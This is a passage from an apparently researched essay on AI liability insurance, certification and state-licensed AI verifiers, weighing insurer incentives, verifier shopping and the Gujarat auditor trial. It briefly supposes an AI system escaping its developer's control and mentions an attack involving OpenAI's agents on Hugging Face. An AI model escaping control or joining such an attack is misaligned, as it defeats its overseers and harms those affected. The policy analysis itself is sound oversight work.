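| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty may push prices beyond what small firms can afford | No |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts of cover | No |
| Public policy | Covering harmful or biased content may offend social norms | No |
| Legal permissibility | Law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing | No |

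Jia and colleagues call the scoring "inherently subjective". (The CSIS paper names average loss as one of the three failures in one place and loss frequency in another. The Geneva Association's own text says average loss.)

A certificate directly reduces information asymmetry. It may also reduce the average loss if the standard requires limits such as the $200 cap on refunds. It does little to reduce the maximum possible loss, as in the example of the thousand firms that all use the same model.

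The problem with average losses may partly be that "AI losses" is too broad a category. They range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay over a chatbot's false statement to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and an average of the two would be of little use to an insurer. An insurer would learn more from the losses caused by AI customer-service agents alone, and a certificate for that kind of product would help define the group.

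Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability are exaggerated. The history of other technologies lends this some support. Insurers also struggled at first with electricity and the internet, and the first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, covered very little. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that every new risk lacks loss data at the start, and that red teaming an AI system is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant.

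By the 1970s, nuclear insurers had estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be right to within a factor of ten. The figure in the latest government report was one in every 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate was impressive, but reactors change slowly, and Trout concedes that AI's rapid change is a real problem for insurers.

### Whether insurance makes companies safer

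An insurer can make money from a policy that makes nobody safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works at AIUC, tries to work out when insurance does reduce harm. Trout says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when it brings companies closer to the right amount of care than lawsuits and the market alone would, even allowing for moral hazard.

For insurers to make companies seek certification, the companies must be taking too little care to begin with, for a reason that an insurer can correct. They may be racing competitors, have overconfident founders, or be unable to pay for the worst harm they could cause (lawyers call such companies "judgment-proof"). The insurer must then do enough to correct the problem, for example by inspecting customers, pricing them individually or paying for safety research. How well it does this depends on the type of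 risk, the customer, the insurer, and how insurers compete.

By this analysis, the refund agent is a rather weak case for insurance. Trout finds much less room for improvement with small risks and with accidents that harm a product's own buyers, because the market already punishes companies for those. The retailer loses money on every wrongful refund whether or not it has insurance, so it already has a good reason to test the agent. This is an awkward conclusion for someone employed by a company that insures AI agents, and it is more credible for that. (AIUC did not fund the research.)

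The best evidence against this mechanism comes from cyber insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (August 2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, write that American officials hoped in 2012 that cyber insurers would spread good security the way fire insurers had spread sprinklers. That didn't work, since most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and better security earned little or no discount.

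Cyber insurers also relied on questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if some of its old accounts lacked it. Insurers had not expected the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe two practices that would be just as damaging in AI. Brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep their assessments light. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because it might help someone who sued. Insurers therefore lost much of the evidence they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

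In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already questioned how far insurers can act as private regulators. Trout cites their paper for cases where insurers failed to coordinate, encouraged box-ticking, or underpriced risk to win customers.

Underpricing could easily ruin the arrangement in the worked example. Suppose a rival insurer wants to grow quickly and offers the same cover for $65,000 with no test. A careful firm prefers this to paying $70,000 with a test, and a careless firm likes it even more. If equal numbers of each sign up, the rival loses an average of $10,000 per policy. But with 100 customers, it has a better than one in five chance of having no claims in a given year, so it could take years to notice its mistake. By then, the insurer that required certificates may have dropped the requirement.

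Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire, and they have agreed on some controls every customer must have. He also argues that crude prices do some good, because a company that deploys more AI will pay more, which should slow a reckless race. That is a fair defence of insurance, but it doesn't help certification, because a company can't lower its premium by passing a test if the premium depends only on how much AI it deploys.

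The two sides disagree less about what to do next. The CSIS paper says the cyber insurers failed because they could not see how customers managed security, and it recommends building independent verification and an incident database for AI from the start. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests without waiting for insurers. Better incident data would help in either case, because insurers could then check whether certified companies have fewer losses than uncertified ones of the same size.

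### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes

Trout thinks insurers could do the most good by covering catastrophes caused by frontier models, the risk they are least willing to insure. An AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or might escape its developer's control. A developer could not pay for all the damage. It also gets only part of the benefit of its safety research, because competitors can use the results too.

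He therefore proposes that government require the few big frontier developers to carry insurance only for catastrophic risks, rather than for routine losses as well. Developers could not meet this requirement with a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive isn't independent enough to stand up to the company that owns it. The best insurer, in his view, would be a mutual, a nonprofit owned by its policyholders. The developers would insure one another, so each would have a reason to make sure the others were careful. If they refused to form a mutual, government could make insurers offer the cover through a shared pool.

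No such fund could pay for the worst outcomes. Trout mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, and he accepts that pooling money doesn't work very well for rare disasters. But he argues that an insurer with billions at stake would inspect developers closely and insist on safeguards. He cites American nuclear power, where insurers rate and inspect plants and serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90 per cent. The government also inspects nuclear plants, however, so it is hard to say how much of that drop is due to insurers.

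The nuclear comparison has another weakness. As the CSIS paper points out, the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one federal regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated companies. Insuring the handful of developers instead of all their customers avoids some of this difficulty, but someone would still have to decide after a disaster whether a particular model had caused it.

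A mutual would resemble Merrill's National Board more closely than any AI insurer does today, because its members would share losses and could agree on one set of tests. Those tests would have to be far stricter than the retailer's, because one failure could bankrupt the mutual.

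## State-licensed verifiers and whether paid testers can be trusted

A state can also encourage companies to get certified by giving certificate holders an advantage if they are sued. Fathom's independent verification organizations (IVOs) are supposed to work this way. The state sets the outcomes, a licensed private verifier writes the technical criteria, and a company whose product passes can use the result in its defence if the product later hurts someone.

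### How a compulsory scheme became voluntary

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, released the first version of this design in December 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) begin by arguing that legislators can't turn their aims into technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, but that if they leave the rules to industry, private companies decide how much risk the public should bear.

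Under this proposal, government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions that a bank's AI may approve. Private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it, perhaps with software that constantly samples the bank's transactions. Government licenses these regulators and audits whether they achieve the outcome, and every bank has to hire one.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes voluntary certification of frontier developers by private bodies that government authorizes. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball named Fathom as one of three institutional homes and thanked its co-founder Andrew Freedman, who had earlier run Colorado's introduction of legal marijuana. By October 2025, Freedman was preparing bills for several states,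 according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Under these bills, companies that met a heightened standard of care in one area, such as children's safety, would receive some protection from liability.

The scheme is voluntary, unlike Hadfield and Clark's version, so a company that expects to fail can stay away. The state therefore has to give companies a good reason to take part, and it offers them protection from lawsuits. Making that protection more valuable to companies leaves injured people worse off.

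### Four versions of the idea

Two states have enacted versions of the IVO, and Ohio and Congress have drafts.

| Text | Status | Who licenses verifiers | Must companies use one? | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Enacted; pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Company may show its verification to the court in some private lawsuits |
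| Ohio, HB 628 | Bill before a House committee | Attorney General | No | Presumption that the company is not liable |
| California, SB 813 | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, for large frontier developers | Center can refer audit findings for enforcement |

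Suppose an app uses AI to advise people on doses of medicine, and a verifier has tested it for dosing errors and passed it. The app then recommends a dangerous dose, and an injured user sues.

Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, the court would apply a rebuttable presumption that the company isn't liable. The user could overturn it only with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil claims normally require. The user would have to show that the company did something on a fixed list, such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or ignoring a correction, and that this caused the injury. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list, so the user would probably lose if the company was careless in a way that it never hid and the verifier never noticed.

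In Connecticut, the company could show the court its verification, and the court would decide how much weight to give it. This may add little, because American courts often already let a defendant show that it followed an industry standard. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) keeps the verification out of cases that the state brings and, like Ohio's bill, covers only private claims for personal injury or property damage. The retailer whose refund agent leaked customers' addresses would get little help from either measure.

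California's law is even weaker. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the fact that someone has performed an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The wording doesn't require the company to have passed, so the user's lawyers could presumably cite a bad audit.

The federal draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the California bill, lists disciplining verifiers and sending cases to the Attorney General among the federal Center's powers. The draft would also restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its two sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, released it on 4 June without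 formally introducing it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Ohio's bill had hearings in March 2026, and Fathom was among the witnesses in favour. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the two-year session ends this month.

California's bill changed the most. The first version gave certified companies "civil immunity" for harms their AI caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", and the main complaint became that certification would protect companies from lawsuits by their victims. By July 2026 the bill no longer granted immunity and instead created a commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The legislature then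 dropped the commission too and gave a smaller job to an existing agency. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0 on 30 August, and the governor signed it on 9 September.

(Older summaries of both state laws can mislead. Some still describe California's abandoned commission, and Connecticut's act repealed and replaced an earlier version of its pilot.)

Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to decide how much danger is acceptable, but the state schemes let private verifiers make the first decision. Connecticut's act requires each applicant to propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets, although Fathom says the state's verifiers will check AI products against safety standards "set by the state". The department then decides whether to approve the applicant. Ohio's bill does much the same. Officials keep some control under this arrangement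 because they can reject bad proposals.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote the Institute for Law & AI's comments on California's AI policy, argues that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will look for lenient ones. Bond issuers did this with credit rating agencies. An issuer could ask several agencies how they were likely to rate a bond and hire the most generous, so a strict agency lost business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

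A verifier would face the same pressure. If it has ten clients paying $20,000 each, failing one of them could cost it a tenth of its income that year. If it passes a dangerous product, the harm may not appear for years, and somebody else will suffer it.

The Dispatch made the same comparison with rating agencies in 2025, when California's bill still offered immunity. In *Private Governance*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, the host asked Hadfield and Freedman about the risk of permissive certifiers and came away thinking that any such system ultimately depends on people in key roles doing their jobs well. That is also true of government inspection, but a government inspector's salary doesn't depend on repeat business from the company being inspected.

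Zeltser has made a related charge against AIUC, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that Zeltser compared this to the rating agencies' business model, in which issuers pay for their own ratings. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it also has an interest here.

AIUC's defenders can argue that an organization that sells insurance will want its certificates to be accurate. The strength of this argument depends on who pays the claims. According to Mindgard, AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and keeps a commission on the premium, while a separate insurer is liable for the claims. If the commission were 20 per cent, AIUC would earn $10,000 on a $50,000 premium, and the insurer would pay if the customer's agent then caused a $5 million loss. AIUC may earn a further commission when losses are low, which would give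 it a financial reason to be strict, though how strong a reason would depend on the size of the two commissions. AIUC also has a reputation to protect, since no insurer would keep backing a standard that lost it money.

Zeltser is fairly relaxed about new certifications and writes that each one "finds its level over several cycles" as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask. Buyers of software security reports can learn this way because they deal with many sellers and read many reports, but an injured member of the public usually hasn't read any.

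### The safeguards in the bills

Supporters of IVOs have several replies to Weil, the most obvious being that the state can take away a bad verifier's licence. Ohio's bill goes furthest. Its Attorney General would have to revoke a licence if a verified product caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, but could give the verifier a chance to fix the problem first. This would punish unlucky verifiers as well as lenient ones, since even a careful verifier that had passed 500 products would probably see one of them hurt somebody. Connecticut's version is more sensible because the harm has to reveal a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.

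A licence alone doesn't make a paid tester trustworthy. The SEC had officially recognised the big credit rating agencies long before 2008, and that recognition made their ratings more valuable without making them more accurate.

The bills also restrict financial ties. Ohio would license only verifiers independent of the AI industry, and would make rules on their funding and boards. California's agency must consider whether a verifier is free of the client's control. A California verifier may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for passing. The company can still hire a different verifier next time, which is the pressure Weil describes.

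Companies that mislead their verifiers can lose their protection. In Ohio, a company loses the presumption if its misrepresentation to its verifier caused the injury. According to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a company that misled its verifier can't use the verification as evidence. These rules should discourage lying, but they don't address lenient verifiers, which a company can satisfy without lying.

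Ohio's bill also has a gap, because it would let a verifier change its tests as soon as it told the Attorney General, who would then have six months to object. This would help verifiers respond quickly to new kinds of attack, but a bad verifier could relax its criteria for a client and use the easier tests for half a year.

The last reply is that insurers will insist on strict verifiers because they pay for the losses. This has some force where the insurer, rather than the AI company, chooses the verifier, as Merrill's backers did, but none of the three state texts gives insurers that role. Strong legal protection for verified companies would also weaken insurers' incentive to be strict. If Ohio's presumption defeats most claims against these companies, their insurers will have fewer losses to pay and less reason to care whether the verification was any good.

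Ohio's Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few court cases, at least in the near term. That makes the presumption less dangerous, but it also gives companies little reason to pay for verification in order to get it.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditor

The best evidence on paid testers comes from audits of factory pollution in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors, as AI companies would under the state schemes. The regulator licensed the auditors and could disqualify them for false reports.

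Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
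- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the plant.
- A separate technical team returned to some plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

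The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The effect is modest, but it is the result that matters most for AI, because better reports are of little use if companies don't change their behavior.

The trial can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the plants received them all together. The measurements were also simpler than AI tests. A particulate reading has a correct value and a legal limit, and a second team can check it a few days later. An AI verifier has to choose which attacks to try, and strict and lenient verifiers may disagree in good faith about what counts as a failure. Still, a second team could rerun a sample of the verifier's tests on the same version of the product and add some attacks of its own.

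None of the three state texts has the government assign the verifier, pays verifiers from a common pool, or rewards them for accuracy. They come closest to the Gujarat trial's repeat measurements. Ohio's licence fees could pay for audits of the verifiers, and Connecticut's verifiers would have to share data with the department, but neither text requires anyone to retest a product. The federal Center would review the results it receives, which is not the same as repeating the test. So the state texts mostly keep the two features Gujarat had before the trial, a licence and the threat of losing it.

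In a June 2026 framework quoted in the California committee's analysis, the AI company Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. Judging by the quoted passages, Anthropic would still let developers choose their evaluators.

Random assignment would be hard at first because there are so few verifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing a related bill. Connecticut will approve at most five verifiers, and they may specialize in different risks, so a company might find only one that covers its product. The company then couldn't shop around, but the verifier would depend heavily on a few clients. Repeat testing would work even with few verifiers. Connecticut's department could retest a few randomly chosen products each year and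 publish how often it disagreed with the original result. The act requires an evaluation of the pilot by the end of 2028, and the rate of disagreement would be far more useful to the evaluators than a count of participating companies.

### Evaluators that companies invite in

The largest AI companies already use outside evaluators, without waiting for licensed verifiers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

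OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can probably learn more than a verifier who visits twice a year, because they can talk to staff and study models before release. But they depend on the company for access, so an evaluator that publishes something embarrassing might not get its agreement renewed, even if it takes no fee.

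Free computing can create a similar dependence. When METR investigated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents, OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free computing credits for the inquiry, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The credits don't show that METR was lenient toward OpenAI. METR could hardly have done the work without a lot of computing, but a common fund could have paid for it instead.

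In December 2026 six AI companies pledged to the White House that they would hire external auditors by the end of the year. A pledge is quicker than a statute, but it lets each company pick its own auditor. Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028. The developers will choose and pay their auditors, who will have to disclose their conflicts of interest and how they managed them.
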